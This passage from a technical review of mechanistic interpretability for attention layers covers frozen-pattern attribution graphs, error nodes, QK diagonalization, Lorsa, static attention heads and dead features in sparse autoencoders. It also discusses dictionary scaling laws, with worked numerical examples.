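Deleting the feature reduces the first value to 1. With the pattern frozen, the output falls to 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 4 = 1.81. In the real model, the first score also falls to 0, so the weights become equal and the output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.50. The frozen model predicts a drop of 0.73, while the true drop is 0.04. If the second token's value were 8 instead of 4, the frozen output would still fall by 0.73, but the true output would rise by 0.89.

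Error nodes have a similar problem. If an MLP layer outputs 10 along some direction and the transcoder predicts 8, the error node supplies 2. After an intervention, the layer might output 6 and the transcoder predict 5. The correct error would now be 1, but the error node still adds the recorded 2, giving a total of 7 instead of 6. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, therefore claims an exact match only for the given input.

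Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and departs from it farther away. They tested their graphs by changing features in the original model and checking the effects, which generally agreed with the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations. In one graph, where the model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" has hardly any influence on the answer. They suspect that the word mainly affects attention patterns, which the graph leaves out.

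A French example from Kamath and colleagues shows such an effect directly. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence asking for the opposite of "petit" (small) with "grand" (large). The earlier graph connected features for "small" to features for "large". When the team analyzed the attention scores, they also found "opposite" features on the query side. When they suppressed those features, the model predicted "large" less strongly and began to predict synonyms of "petit". A graph with frozen attention patterns could show the path from "small" to "large", but not how it depended on the "opposite" features in the query.

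Even when attention patterns can respond, a graph may be wrong because it is built on the assumption that the same features stay active. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies local replacement to a diffusion transformer that processes text and images, states this as a condition for its features to interact linearly. Karl Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often the condition fails between residual-stream SAEs in neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. These SAEs used TopK, so a feature just below the cut-off has zero activation until an intervention raises it above the cut-off.

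In 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair of SAEs, deleting one feature changed which features the next SAE selected. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. For one pair in Pythia-70M, the standard graph's median error was 0.739, where 1 is the score for predicting no change. Reapplying the TopK rule to the predicted scores reduced the error to 0.121. Li's derivatives include the attention layer's first-order response, so frozen patterns did not cause the larger error.

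But the improvement did not carry over to the model's behaviour. When Li wrote the predicted features back into the model, the corrected graph was worse at predicting how the intervention changed the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. The features that switched on or off added up to a larger change than the change in the model's own activation, so some of the switching is a side effect of the SAE's cut-off.

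### Heads that compensate for other heads

Freezing patterns also prevents later heads from compensating when an earlier one fails. In the Aunt Sally experiment, Kamath and colleagues could intervene on far fewer heads once they froze the patterns of the others, and they suspect this is because the other heads could no longer compensate. They leave a fuller study of this compensation to future work.

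Suppose one head adds 3 to the score for "Sally", and a later head adds 2 only when the first one fails. Disabling the first head lowers the score by 3 with frozen patterns and by 1 in the live model. The live result measures how much the model depends on the head. The frozen result measures only the head's own contribution, so using it to predict the live result would overestimate the effect threefold.

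Compensation by later heads may also inflate a dictionary's score. If researchers replace one layer's attention output and the reconstruction loses a name, a later head can still copy that name from the earlier text and raise the loss recovered. When researchers replace every attention layer, the later head's output also passes through a dictionary, which may lose the same name. Single-layer scores could therefore overestimate how well the model performs when every attention layer is reconstructed. But compensation isn't guaranteed, and an error can also cause a later head to attend to the wrong token.

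### Why error nodes come to dominate

Kamath and colleagues chose residual-stream SAEs for their graphs because the two alternatives, attention-output SAEs and multi-token transcoders, accumulated errors across layers until error nodes dominated.

Errors accumulate with attention-output SAEs because each SAE describes only its own layer's addition to the residual stream, so a feature at layer 10 can receive contributions from the error nodes of all earlier layers. A residual-stream SAE describes the entire sum at its layer, so its features receive contributions only from the features and error node one layer back.

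The problem remains for long chains. If features supply 80% of the input at each layer and the error node supplies the rest, a trace back through five layers can attribute only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the original effect to features. The graphs also lose the linear steps through MLP layers that transcoders provide, so an attribution may hold only very close to the activations on that prompt. Kamath and colleagues give no figures for how much worse the other two methods were.

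Jermyn and colleagues had earlier added attention-output SAEs to graphs based on cross-layer transcoders. The SAEs showed the layer and token where attention acted, which the transcoders alone did not. The improvement was smaller than they expected because many of the new features resembled features already in the graph or were easy to guess from them.

### Rebuilding patterns from query and key features

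Researchers who want to explain the patterns instead of freezing them need an approximation made of interpretable parts. Jermyn and colleagues tried a method they call QK diagonalization. One encoder turns a head's queries into features and another does the same for its keys. Each query feature interacts with exactly one key feature, so the reconstructed score is

ŝ_ij = Σₘ fₘ(i) gₘ(j),

where fₘ(i) is the strength of query feature m at token i and gₘ(j) is the strength of its partner at token j. A softmax turns these scores into a pattern, and training reduces the squared difference from the original pattern while keeping few features active.

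Each term is rank-one, meaning that its table of scores for all pairs of tokens is the product of one column and one row. With such features, Jermyn and colleagues struggled to bring the normalised squared error down to about 0.25 while keeping L0, the number of active features, well below the head's dimension. The limit on L0 matters because a head's scores can always be decomposed exactly into no more terms than the head has dimensions, so a description with that many active features would be no simpler than the head itself.

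Adding more features didn't help. In almost every version, about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all the effect, whatever the total number. In versions trained on a single head, the other features were dead or almost never active. In versions trained on several heads together, the other features tended to cancel out, with half raising the scores and half lowering them. The induction features were often interpretable. Some matched surnames, and others matched syllables starting with C or K.

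Jermyn and colleagues think the problem is more likely that rank-one features are unsuited to the task than that training failed. They were moving to features with several dimensions on both the query and key sides. Their error of 0.25 isn't comparable to an FVU of 25% for z, because an error in the pattern changes the output only if the affected tokens have different values.

A less restrictive design lets every query feature interact with every key feature:

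ŝ_ij = Σₘ Σₙ fₘ(i) M_mn gₙ(j).

The table M contains the strength of each interaction, and a second stage of training can remove the pairs that don't affect the pattern. Training targets the pattern rather than the queries and keys, as in QK diagonalization. Many differences in score have almost no effect on the pattern. If one token has a score of 5, changing another token's score from −8 to −5 alters its weight by less than 0.0001. A dictionary trained to reconstruct queries and keys would use part of its capacity on such differences.

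In three layers of GPT-2 Small, dictionaries of this kind reproduced the patterns closely with 14 to 20 active features on each side. Training could remove over 99.9% of the possible interactions, leaving between 25,000 and 51,000. The contrast with QK diagonalization suggests that forcing each feature to have a single partner is too restrictive. But the two efforts used different models and error measures, so the restriction may not explain the difference.

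### Lorsa with the original patterns

Lorsa allows a direct test of how much the patterns contribute to a replacement layer's error. He and colleagues trained it with three treatments of the query and key weights:

| Query and key weights | FVU of the attention output |
|---|---|
| Original weights, held fixed | 12.4% |
| Original weights at the start, then trained | 11.2% |
| Random weights at the start, then trained | 11.3% |

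When Lorsa computes its patterns with the original heads' weights on the original inputs, it should have no pattern error, but it leaves 12.4% of the variance unexplained. Most of the error must come from other restrictions, such as the limit on active heads and the single output direction for each head. Allowing the weights to change removes only about a tenth of the error.

The two trained versions perform almost equally well, so Lorsa doesn't need the original weights even as a starting point. He and colleagues conclude that Lorsa learns information that the original query and key weights lack, but it may only be fitting the outputs better.

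Lorsa needs enough different attention patterns. Its error rose sharply when it had fewer independent sets of query and key weights than the original layer had heads.

### One fixed pattern for all texts

A local replacement model uses a different frozen pattern for each prompt. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger simplification in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, where a head uses the same pattern for every text. The head still mixes the current text's values, but its queries and keys have no effect.

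The best fixed pattern by squared error is the average pattern. For any one attention weight A with average Ā, replacing it with a constant P costs

E[(A − P)²] = E[(A − Ā)²] + (Ā − P)².

When P = Ā, the second term is zero and the remaining error is the first term, the variance. A weight that is 0.9 in half of all texts and 0.1 in the rest has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16. If it is 0.55 in half and 0.45 in the rest, the average is the same but the variance is 0.0025. Li and colleagues therefore replaced the heads whose patterns varied least.

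They trained a model of 124 million parameters on texts of about 4,000 tokens and fixed the attention patterns of 25% of its heads halfway through training. By the end, perplexity was 0.77% higher than with ordinary attention. Choosing the heads at random, with the same number per layer, nearly doubled this increase. Fixing 50% of the heads raised perplexity by 2.5%. In a model of a billion parameters, fixing 25% of the heads raised it by 0.51%.

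Fixing 25% of the heads only after training had ended raised perplexity by 8.2%. This is a loss increase of 0.079, compared with 0.008 for the model that could adapt. The larger number is the relevant one for interpreting an existing model, because further training lets the other parameters compensate for the fixed patterns. Fixing fewer heads can reduce performance only slightly, even without further training. In Qwen3-4B, fixing 10% of heads lowered accuracy on five tasks by an average of 0.37 percentage points, with individual changes between −1.13 and +0.33.

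The heads with stable patterns were mostly in the early layers. Compared with other heads in the same layers, they spread their attention more widely and gave 19% of it to the most recent 64 tokens, against 41% for the others. For these heads, Li and colleagues could replace the full average pattern with two lists of preferences, one for absolute positions and one for distances:

P_ij = exp(α(j) + ρ(i − j)) / Zᵢ,

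where Zᵢ makes the weights sum to one. Using the lists changed the final perplexity by less than 0.014%. Much of what these heads do with position therefore has a short description, even though their outputs depend on the text through the values.

A small variance doesn't guarantee a small effect on the model, because the pattern part of the error also depends on the values. How much the replacement changed the residual stream's direction predicted the immediate damage from freezing a single head better than variance did. Variance was the better predictor only after further training.

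### Dropping the smallest weights

Another way to simplify a pattern is to keep its largest weights, set the others to zero and rescale the rest so that they sum to one. If the kept weights add up to τ, the truncated output is (1/τ) Σ_kept pⱼvⱼ. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SpargeAttention2*, split the resulting error into two terms:

o − o_trunc = Σ_dropped pⱼvⱼ + (1 − 1/τ) Σ_kept pⱼvⱼ.

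The first term is what the dropped tokens contributed. The second comes from rescaling the kept tokens, and is negative for positive values because 1/τ is greater than one. The two terms combine into

o − o_trunc = (1 − τ)(v̄_dropped − v̄_kept),

where each v̄ is the average value of that group, weighted by attention. Truncation is harmless if the two groups have the same average value, however much weight it removes.

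Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the values are 0, 4, 2 and 2. The first token is an attention sink, and the full output is 1.2. Keeping the two largest weights gives τ = 0.8. The dropped tokens contributed 0.4, but rescaling the kept weights adds back 0.2, so the error is 0.2. Keeping only the largest weight leaves just the sink, and the output is zero. Removing the sink because its value is zero causes an even larger error, since the remaining weights grow by a factor of 2.5 and the output rises to 3. A sink with a value of zero still affects the output because it keeps the other weights small.

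Zhang and colleagues measured these errors in models that generate video, so the numbers may not transfer to language models. They compared keeping a fixed share of the tokens with keeping the largest weights up to a fixed total, and with a combination of both. All three methods kept the same number of weights:

| Original pattern | Fixed share of tokens | Fixed total weight | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
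| Nearly even | 0.415 | 0.373 | 0.371 |
| Concentrated on few tokens | 0.166 | 0.216 | 0.167 |

The figures are absolute differences between the outputs, relative to the full output. Evenly spread attention is harder to truncate because its many small weights add up. Keeping a fixed total of attention weight works badly for concentrated patterns because an attention sink can account for most of that total.

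Fine-tuning a model with truncated attention made its attention patterns more concentrated and lowered the error from 0.49 to 0.41 at the same sparsity. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) uses further training to make GPT-2's attention sparse for interpretability. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key tokens than the ordinary one, and 3.4 times fewer heads, to account for 90% of a connection between two features. A graph for "The opposite of 'large' is" had five heads instead of more than forty. The explanation applies to the retrained model, which may not compute its answers as the original does.

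### Replacing every layer

A complete replacement model uses sparse modules for both MLP and attention layers. OpenMOSS's version for Qwen3-1.7B combines transcoders with Lorsa, and Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page dates the release to April 2026. The model's graphs have separate nodes for Lorsa heads and list the query-key feature pairs that contribute most to each head's attention. OpenMOSS doesn't seem to have published per-layer or whole-model error figures for the Qwen version.

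The closest figures come from *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), which trained transcoders and Lorsa modules on a chess model. In every layer, the average length of the error was less than 0.3 times that of the original output, and the modules explained more than 60% of the variance, so the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) could approach 40% in the worst layer. Lorsa explained less variance in the middle layers, which the paper attributes to more complex and nonlinear movement of information there.

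These figures compare each module with the layer it replaces, but don't measure what happens when each module works from the output of other modules. In that case, errors from earlier layers enter Lorsa's queries and keys, and the pattern part of the error returns. In earlier work, He and colleagues replaced both kinds of layer in a two-layer language model and recovered an induction circuit. They found no behaviour more interesting than this and no graphs that involved transcoder features, which they attributed to the model's limited abilities.

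*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* argues that a replacement model should explain behaviour on its own and respond to changes as the original does. Its experiments include Qwen3-1.7B but replace only MLP layers. To test a replacement model that also includes Lorsa, a researcher could run each Lorsa module on the original inputs and record its attention patterns. They could then run the whole replacement model twice, once with those patterns frozen and once with Lorsa recomputing them. Comparing the two runs' KL divergence from the original model would show how much the pattern errors add to the total error.

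## Whether larger dictionaries close the gaps

A "larger" dictionary can mean more entries, more live entries (entries that ever become active), or more features active on each token (a higher L0). These help with different gaps, because a rare feature needs a live entry of its own, while a weak feature, even one present on most tokens, mainly needs a higher L0.

The average live feature is active on a share of tokens equal to L0 divided by the number of live entries. Adding entries that stay dead doesn't change this share. With an L0 of 50, the average live feature is active on one token in 320 if the dictionary has 16,000 live entries, and on one in 20,000 if it has a million.

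Wang and colleagues published figures that allow a fairly clean separation. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 entries on the attention output of layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, once in the ordinary way and once with an initialisation that leaves almost no dead features:

| L0 | Live entries, ordinary | Normalised squared error | Live entries, new initialisation | Normalised squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
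| 40 | 12,373 | 0.363 | 32,757 | 0.337 |
| 50 | 16,624 | 0.334 | 32,764 | 0.317 |
| 60 | 20,529 | 0.311 | 32,765 | 0.300 |
| 80 | 26,457 | 0.278 | 32,767 | 0.273 |

At an L0 of 40, the new initialisation multiplies the number of live entries by 2.6 and lowers the error by 7%. Doubling L0 to 80 with the same initialisation lowers the error by 19% and leaves the number of live entries almost unchanged. Based on ordinary training, doubling L0 would be expected to lower the error by 24%, but there the number of live entries also doubles.

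These errors hardly affect the model's predictions on average. At an L0 of 50, inserting the reconstruction raised the model's loss by about 0.008 with either initialisation, even though about a third of the normalised error remained.

### Effective rank

Wang and colleagues link dead features to the number of dimensions that attention outputs occupy. They measure this with the effective rank. After subtracting the mean activation, they compute the singular values σₖ, which are proportional to the activations' standard deviations along a set of perpendicular directions. They then calculate

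pₖ = σₖ / Σσ, effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ).

The effective rank ranges from 1, when the activations vary along only one direction, to the full number of dimensions, when they vary equally in every direction.

The toy layer from the first section shows how the output matrix can lower the effective rank. Its matrix doubles head 1's entry in z and shrinks head 2's to a tenth. If the two entries vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, z has an effective rank of 2. The attention output has standard deviations of 2 and 0.1, so the shares are 0.952 and 0.048 and the effective rank is 1.21.

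Something similar happens in Llama-3.1-8B. The amount of variation in the attention output mostly follows that of z along the strongest directions, but the output matrix causes most of the decline along the weakest ones. Wang and colleagues suggest, as an intuitive explanation, that the model's 32 heads can each write to 128 dimensions and would fill all 4,096 only if no two heads overlapped.

The first section's figures of about 60% for attention outputs and 90% elsewhere are effective ranks divided by the number of dimensions. At layer 15, the attention output has an effective rank of about 2,500 out of 4,096. The leading 39.1% of its dimensions are enough to recover over 99% of the loss, while MLP outputs need 95.3% and the residual stream 96.9%. The other 60.9% of attention dimensions may still carry information, because information that matters only on rare tokens has little effect on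 the average loss.

The attention output had a lower effective rank than the residual stream in most of the models and datasets tested, but not all. The order was reversed in Qwen3-4B (1,122 for the attention output against 990 for the residual stream) and in Qwen3-8B on computer code (2,410 against 2,000).

Before calculating the ranks, Wang and colleagues excluded activations whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean. These outliers would add a lot of variance to a few directions, so including them would probably lower the measured rank further. The exclusion therefore doesn't explain the 60% figure, but how these activations affect SAE training remains unknown from this analysis.

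### How many entries stay dead

In this work a feature counts as dead if it is never active in 10 million tokens. The table gives the dead share in Llama-3.1-8B as the dictionary grows from 16,384 to 65,536 entries:

| Site (effective rank) | L0 = 32 | L0 = 64 | L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention output (2,351) | 85% → 94% | 67% → 83% | 50% → 65% |
| Layer 7, residual stream (3,664) | 2% → 17% | under 1% | under 1% |
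| Layer 15, attention output (2,506) | 69% → 87% | 42% → 67% | 15% → 37% |
| Layer 15, residual stream (3,611) | 27% → 61% | 2% → 19% | under 1% |
| Layer 23, attention output (2,654) | 58% → 79% | 42% → 67% | 22% → 53% |
| Layer 23, residual stream (3,634) | 0% → 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

Some of the extra entries are useful. At layer 7 with an L0 of 32, quadrupling the dictionary raises the number of live attention features from about 2,500 to 3,900. At layer 15 with an L0 of 128, it raises the number from 13,900 to 41,200. A higher L0 therefore also makes added entries more useful.

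*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) found much the same at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, in SAEs trained on only 50 million tokens. Tripling the dictionary size at a fixed L0 raised the share of dead features from 77.4% to 89.4%. In an SAE of the original size that scores features by cosine similarity, only 28.2% were dead. An ordinary SAE needed three times as many features and three times the L0 to match its reconstruction.

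Public Llama Scope SAEs, all with 32,768 entries and an L0 of 50, give some support to the link between low effective rank and dead features. Dead features were common at every attention output and at the last two MLP outputs, which also have a low effective rank. The problem therefore seems to depend more on the effective rank of the activations than on the type of layer.

But the correlation is far from exact. The residual streams at layers 15 and 23 differ by less than 1% in effective rank, yet at an L0 of 32, 61% of features are dead in the largest dictionary at layer 15 and 1% at layer 23. Wang and colleagues say they haven't established the causal mechanism, and suggest optimisation dynamics and competition between features as possibilities.

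### Large averages as another cause of death

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a different cause. Some activations have a large component that is nearly the same on every token. If w holds a feature's encoder weights and μ is the mean activation, the feature's score at the start of training is

w · μ + w · (x − μ).

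The mean contributes a constant, and only the other term varies with the token. If the constant is −10 and the other term ranges from −3 to 3, the feature can never activate. If the constant is +10, the feature is selected on nearly every token, displacing other features.

Simon and colleagues measure the problem by γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, the length of the mean divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. Under a Gaussian assumption, the share of features whose score is negative on every token is

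Φ(−C/γ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for 100,000 tokens. At γ = 1 this is almost zero, and at γ = 10 it is about a third. Competition for places kills many more. With 64 places for 8,192 features, their formula implies that about 98% never win one at γ = 10.

Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ predicted how many features were dead at the start, with rank correlations of 0.82 for death by negative scores and 0.89 for death by competition. Starting the SAE's offset b at the centre of the activations removed nearly all of these deaths. In the protein model ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 entries captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, and an uncentred one with 8,192 entries captured 73.

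These tests used the residual stream, where GPT-2 and Pythia had a low γ and gained little from centring. It is less clear whether large means kill features in attention-output SAEs. Wang and colleagues start both SAE offsets at zero, so a large mean could have this effect, and their effective rank can't reveal a large mean because they subtract it first. On the other hand, an auxiliary loss revived almost all their dead features, and Simon and colleagues found that this remedy stops working when γ is very high. Training an ordinary attention SAE with its offset started at the mean would show how many features die for this reason.

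Simon and colleagues also examined low-rank activations. In the genomic model Evo1, four of 4,096 dimensions contain 99% of the variance. Nearly all the selected features are ones that happen to align with those four dimensions, and 73% of the features are dead at the start even after centring.

Attention outputs are much less extreme. Simon and colleagues consider centring insufficient when the effective rank is below about 2% of the dimensions. They calculate effective rank from shares of variance instead of standard deviation, which gives lower values (1.02 instead of 1.21 for the toy output), but the effective rank of attention outputs is probably still far above 2%. When variance is spread over a thousand or more dimensions, random directions all capture similar amounts of it, so competition between features starts out fairly even. Most feature deaths in attention SAEs may therefore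 happen during training.

### Starting features in the active subspace

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, changes only the starting weights:

1. Collect a batch of activations and subtract their mean.
2. Use a singular value decomposition to find the directions in which they vary, in order of size.
3. Keep the leading directions, by default 768 of the 4,096.
4. Start the dictionary with random directions, then project each one onto the space that the kept directions span.
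5. Copy the projected directions into the encoder and train as usual.

On average, a random direction has only 768/4,096, or 19%, of its squared length in this space. When a feature with a random direction becomes active, most of its output lies in directions where the activations vary less, and much of that output is error. Training can correct this by turning the direction or by making the feature less active, but making it less active might push it out of the top K permanently. This would explain why the initialisation helps, though nobody has shown that this happens.

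Keeping anywhere from 256 to 2,048 directions worked acceptably, but a random subspace made training worse, so the benefit depends on the choice of subspace. The method barely helped with the residual stream at layer 15. It also failed for attention outputs when training began with a high L0 and lowered it gradually. In the JumpReLU version of that schedule, features tended to drift out of the subspace during the early phase. A version of the method applied to Lorsa sharply reduced the number of dead heads and improved reconstruction.

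Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,000 to a million entries on the attention output at layer 15, with an L0 of 50. In the largest ordinary SAE, 87% of the features were dead. The new initialisation lowered the error at every size, but many features in the largest dictionaries were still dead. Adding an optimiser called SparseAdam reduced the share of dead features to below 1% at a million entries and gave the lowest error at large sizes.

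Optimisers usually keep a running average of past gradients for each weight. For a feature that is rarely active, this average becomes outdated, and the next update can be so large that it makes the feature inactive again. SparseAdam updates the average and the weights only when the feature is active.

A million live features is several times Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a dictionary of this size could in principle hold whole families of copying features. The experiments don't establish that it does, because Wang and colleagues counted live features and measured average error but didn't check which tokens the features could represent.

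### Live entries that add little

The auxiliary loss (AuxK) trains a selection of dead features to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. At the largest sizes, it left fewer dead features than the new initialisation alone, but its reconstruction error was higher. Wang and colleagues conclude that the features it revives contribute little to reconstruction.

Their results for smaller dictionaries support only a milder version of this. At layer 7, with 32,768 entries and an L0 of 50:

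| Training | Dead features | Normalised squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25,836 | 0.329 |
| Auxiliary loss | 98 | 0.298 |
| New initialisation | 5,308 | 0.289 |

The auxiliary loss lowered the error by 9%. The new initialisation lowered it by 12% with about 5,000 fewer live features, so the error depends on the features' directions as well as on how many are live.

The extra features seem about as good as those from ordinary training. In a blind rating, 31 of 50 features from the new initialisation showed a clear pattern with at most two exceptions, compared with 30 of 50 from ordinary training.

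They also barely reduce the error in what Wang and colleagues call the dead subspace, the directions in which attention outputs hardly vary. In their measurements, the new initialisation lowered this error only from 0.00350 to 0.00334, and neither SAE had a live feature with a cosine similarity to the subspace above 0.15. The subspace may contain no features of its own, or its signals may be too weak for an SAE to learn.

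PCA whitening, which rescales the activations to vary equally in every direction, would give these weak signals as much influence on the loss as strong ones. Whitening eliminated dead features at the start of training in every model Simon and colleagues tested. But for attention outputs, it might use dictionary entries on directions that the output matrix had nearly removed.

### Whether the error has a floor

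If every gap came from a shortage of entries, the error should keep falling towards zero as the dictionary grows. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that it doesn't in the residual stream of GPT-4. The fitted law for n entries and k active features is

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log n − 0.042 log k log n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k).

The second exponential doesn't contain n, so it is a floor that added entries can't lower. Putting numbers into the formula gives these normalised errors:

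| Entries | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 33,000 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 17 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| no limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

With a million entries and 32 active features, the error floor already makes up more than half of the remaining error. Quadrupling the number of active features lowers the floor by only 11%, but it also makes added entries more effective at reducing error.

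According to the formula, with a dictionary of 33,000 entries, doubling k from 32 to 64 reduces the error as much as using 2.9 times as many entries. With a million entries, the same doubling is equivalent to using about 7 times as many. The formula holds only while k is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial once k approaches the number of dimensions.

*The Geometric Wall* (2026) reports that the original researchers first fitted a law without a floor, then added one when the error began to level off in wider dictionaries. When the floor is small compared with the rest of the error, both laws fit about equally well. A curve that looks straight over a modest range of sizes is therefore weak evidence against a floor.

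The evidence doesn't establish whether larger dictionaries close the gaps for attention outputs. He and colleagues plotted scaling curves for SAEs and Lorsa at layer 3 of Pythia-160M, varying the number of parameters and active features. Lorsa again had the higher loss. They don't report an estimate of the floor for either method. Wang and colleagues' curves reach a million entries, but the curves are used to compare training methods, not to estimate a floor.

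Dead features make attention curves especially easy to misread. Suppose the error is proportional to the number of live entries raised to the power −0.2. In the layer 7 dictionaries with an L0 of 32, quadrupling the total number of entries multiplies the number of live ones by only 1.57. Plotted against total entries, the error would fall with an exponent of about −0.065 and seem to approach a floor, even though the activations themselves impose no floor. The dictionaries trained with SparseAdam would give the best test, since nearly all their entries are live. A researcher could fit both laws to the smaller SparseAdam dictionaries and see which better predicts the error of the largest.

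### Larger dictionaries and the same difficult tokens

A larger dictionary can lower average error and still reconstruct the same contexts poorly. Engels and colleagues compared residual-stream SAEs of different widths at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, all with an L0 near 60. For each pair, they multiplied the smaller SAE's squared error on every token by a single constant and checked how well this predicted the larger SAE's error. The predictions were good, though less so for pairs that differed more in size, which means that larger SAEs mostly had high error in the same contexts as smaller ones.

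This result shows that larger dictionaries bring no special improvement on the hardest tokens, but the small and large SAEs may still miss different information. Suppose a small SAE has squared errors of 10 and 40 on two tokens, and a larger one has 6 and 24. Multiplying the small SAE's errors by 0.6 predicts the larger one's exactly, yet the larger SAE may have learned new features that reduced both errors by 40%.

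At a fixed L0, the part of the error that a linear function of the activation can predict shrank as SAEs grew. The nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as a share of the activation's variance over several orders of magnitude in width. Engels and colleagues infer that the new features larger SAEs learn were previously part of the linear error. They also extrapolate that some linear error would remain at very large widths, so the remaining error would not be entirely nonlinear.

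As dictionary size increased, the nonlinear part stayed constant only in the middle layers studied in most detail. In several other layers, it fell somewhat. A higher L0 also lowered it, which is another reason to vary L0 and dictionary size separately. Repeating the comparison on z or the attention output would require SAEs of several sizes at the same L0, with few dead features.

### Curved families that absorb entries

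New live entries can also go to features that the dictionary already represents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* treats training as an allocation problem. If feature i occurs on a share pᵢ of tokens and causes a loss Lᵢ(nᵢ) when it has nᵢ entries, the SAE minimises

Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N.

A dictionary needs only one entry for a feature that is either on or off, but it may benefit from many for a feature that varies along a curved surface, such as a circle or a sphere, with the loss on that feature falling slowly as n^(−β), where n is the number of entries used for it.

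Take a curved feature that occurs on a tenth of all tokens, has β = 0.05, and already has 1,000 entries. One more entry lowers the average loss by about

p × β × n^(−1−β) = 0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000^(−1.05) ≈ 3.5 per million.

The copying feature from the section on rare tokens is active on one token in 1.14 million. If its strength is 1, an entry for it would lower the loss by at most 0.9 per million. The curved feature would therefore have 1,001 entries before the copying feature had one.

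How much this matters at scale depends on how quickly features become rare. Suppose the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)). If β is greater than α, the number of distinct features represented grows in proportion to the number of dictionary entries, N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary with ten times as many entries represents only five times as many features. In one simulation with a single curved feature of this kind, a dictionary with 100 million entries represented just 3 million features.

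Real SAEs may not behave this way. In experiments with artificial data, hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions gave β of about 0.05 and could occupy at least 10,000 dictionary entries. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they do when a feature's strength varies, the loss stopped improving after about two entries per dimension. The paper describes this as probably the strongest argument against the problem arising in real SAEs.

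The evidence on α is weaker. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, the frequency of the ith most common learned feature fell roughly as i^(−0.74) and i^(−0.57). The paper estimates α at about 0.5 to 0.7 from these results. By its own definition, however, 0.74 and 0.57 are values of 1 + α, so α would be negative, which would rule out the harmful case over the measured range. Neither interpretation is certain, because learned features may not correspond one to one with the model's own.

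If many dictionary entries covered one small surface, neighbouring directions would be nearly identical. A direct search of residual-stream SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B found no large group of such entries. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 features with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one SAE examined closely, that neighbour was always dead.

Curved features in attention outputs may not need as many dictionary entries as these hollow spheres did. A head multiplies whatever it moves by an attention weight, so a curved feature that reaches z usually varies in strength. The artificial data needed few entries when strength varied in this way. Curved position signals may be an exception, because the attention weights themselves trace the curve.

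### One dictionary for two layers

A larger dictionary may not help if its design doesn't suit the signal. For example, adding features did not improve QK diagonalization. A different design might represent the same information with fewer active features.

Jermyn and colleagues trained a joint SAE on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 of an 18-layer model, which they chose because these layers had the clearest induction heads. The joint SAE matched the error of two separate SAEs at about half their total L0, and at equal L0 its normalised squared error was about 0.3 lower. By comparison, doubling the live entries in Wang and colleagues' SAE at an L0 of 50 lowered the error by only 0.017, though the two experiments used different models and sites.

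Features shared between the layers would explain the saving. With 20 active features in each layer, separate SAEs use 40 in total, but a joint SAE needs only 20 if each of its features describes both layers. Sharing alone can at most halve L0, so the result suggests a great deal of overlap.

However, Jermyn and colleagues combined the separate errors by adding the two normalised values and dividing by √2, which may exaggerate the gain. If each error is a fraction of its layer's variance and the layers have equal variance, the sum should be divided by 2 instead. Dividing by √2 turns two errors of 0.7 into a combined error of 0.99, so a joint SAE with the same error of 0.7 would seem to have improved by 0.29. Unless their normalisation compensates for this, part of the reported gain comes from dividing by the wrong number.

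The choice of site also matters, because value vectors are linear functions of the normalised residual stream, and much of the residual stream's content at layer 4 is still there at layer 10. A joint SAE can therefore use fewer features than separate SAEs just because both layers read the same information. Shared inputs don't require the two layers to move that information together or write the same thing, though Jermyn and colleagues take the result as significant evidence for attention representations that span layers.

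Their work combining cross-layer attention-output SAEs with cross-layer transcoders bears more directly on the question. The combination gave a better trade-off between error and L0 than transcoders and ordinary attention-output SAEs, and somewhat simpler attribution graphs, but they report no figures for the improvement. A comparison at equal numbers of live entries would show how much of it comes from sharing features across layers.
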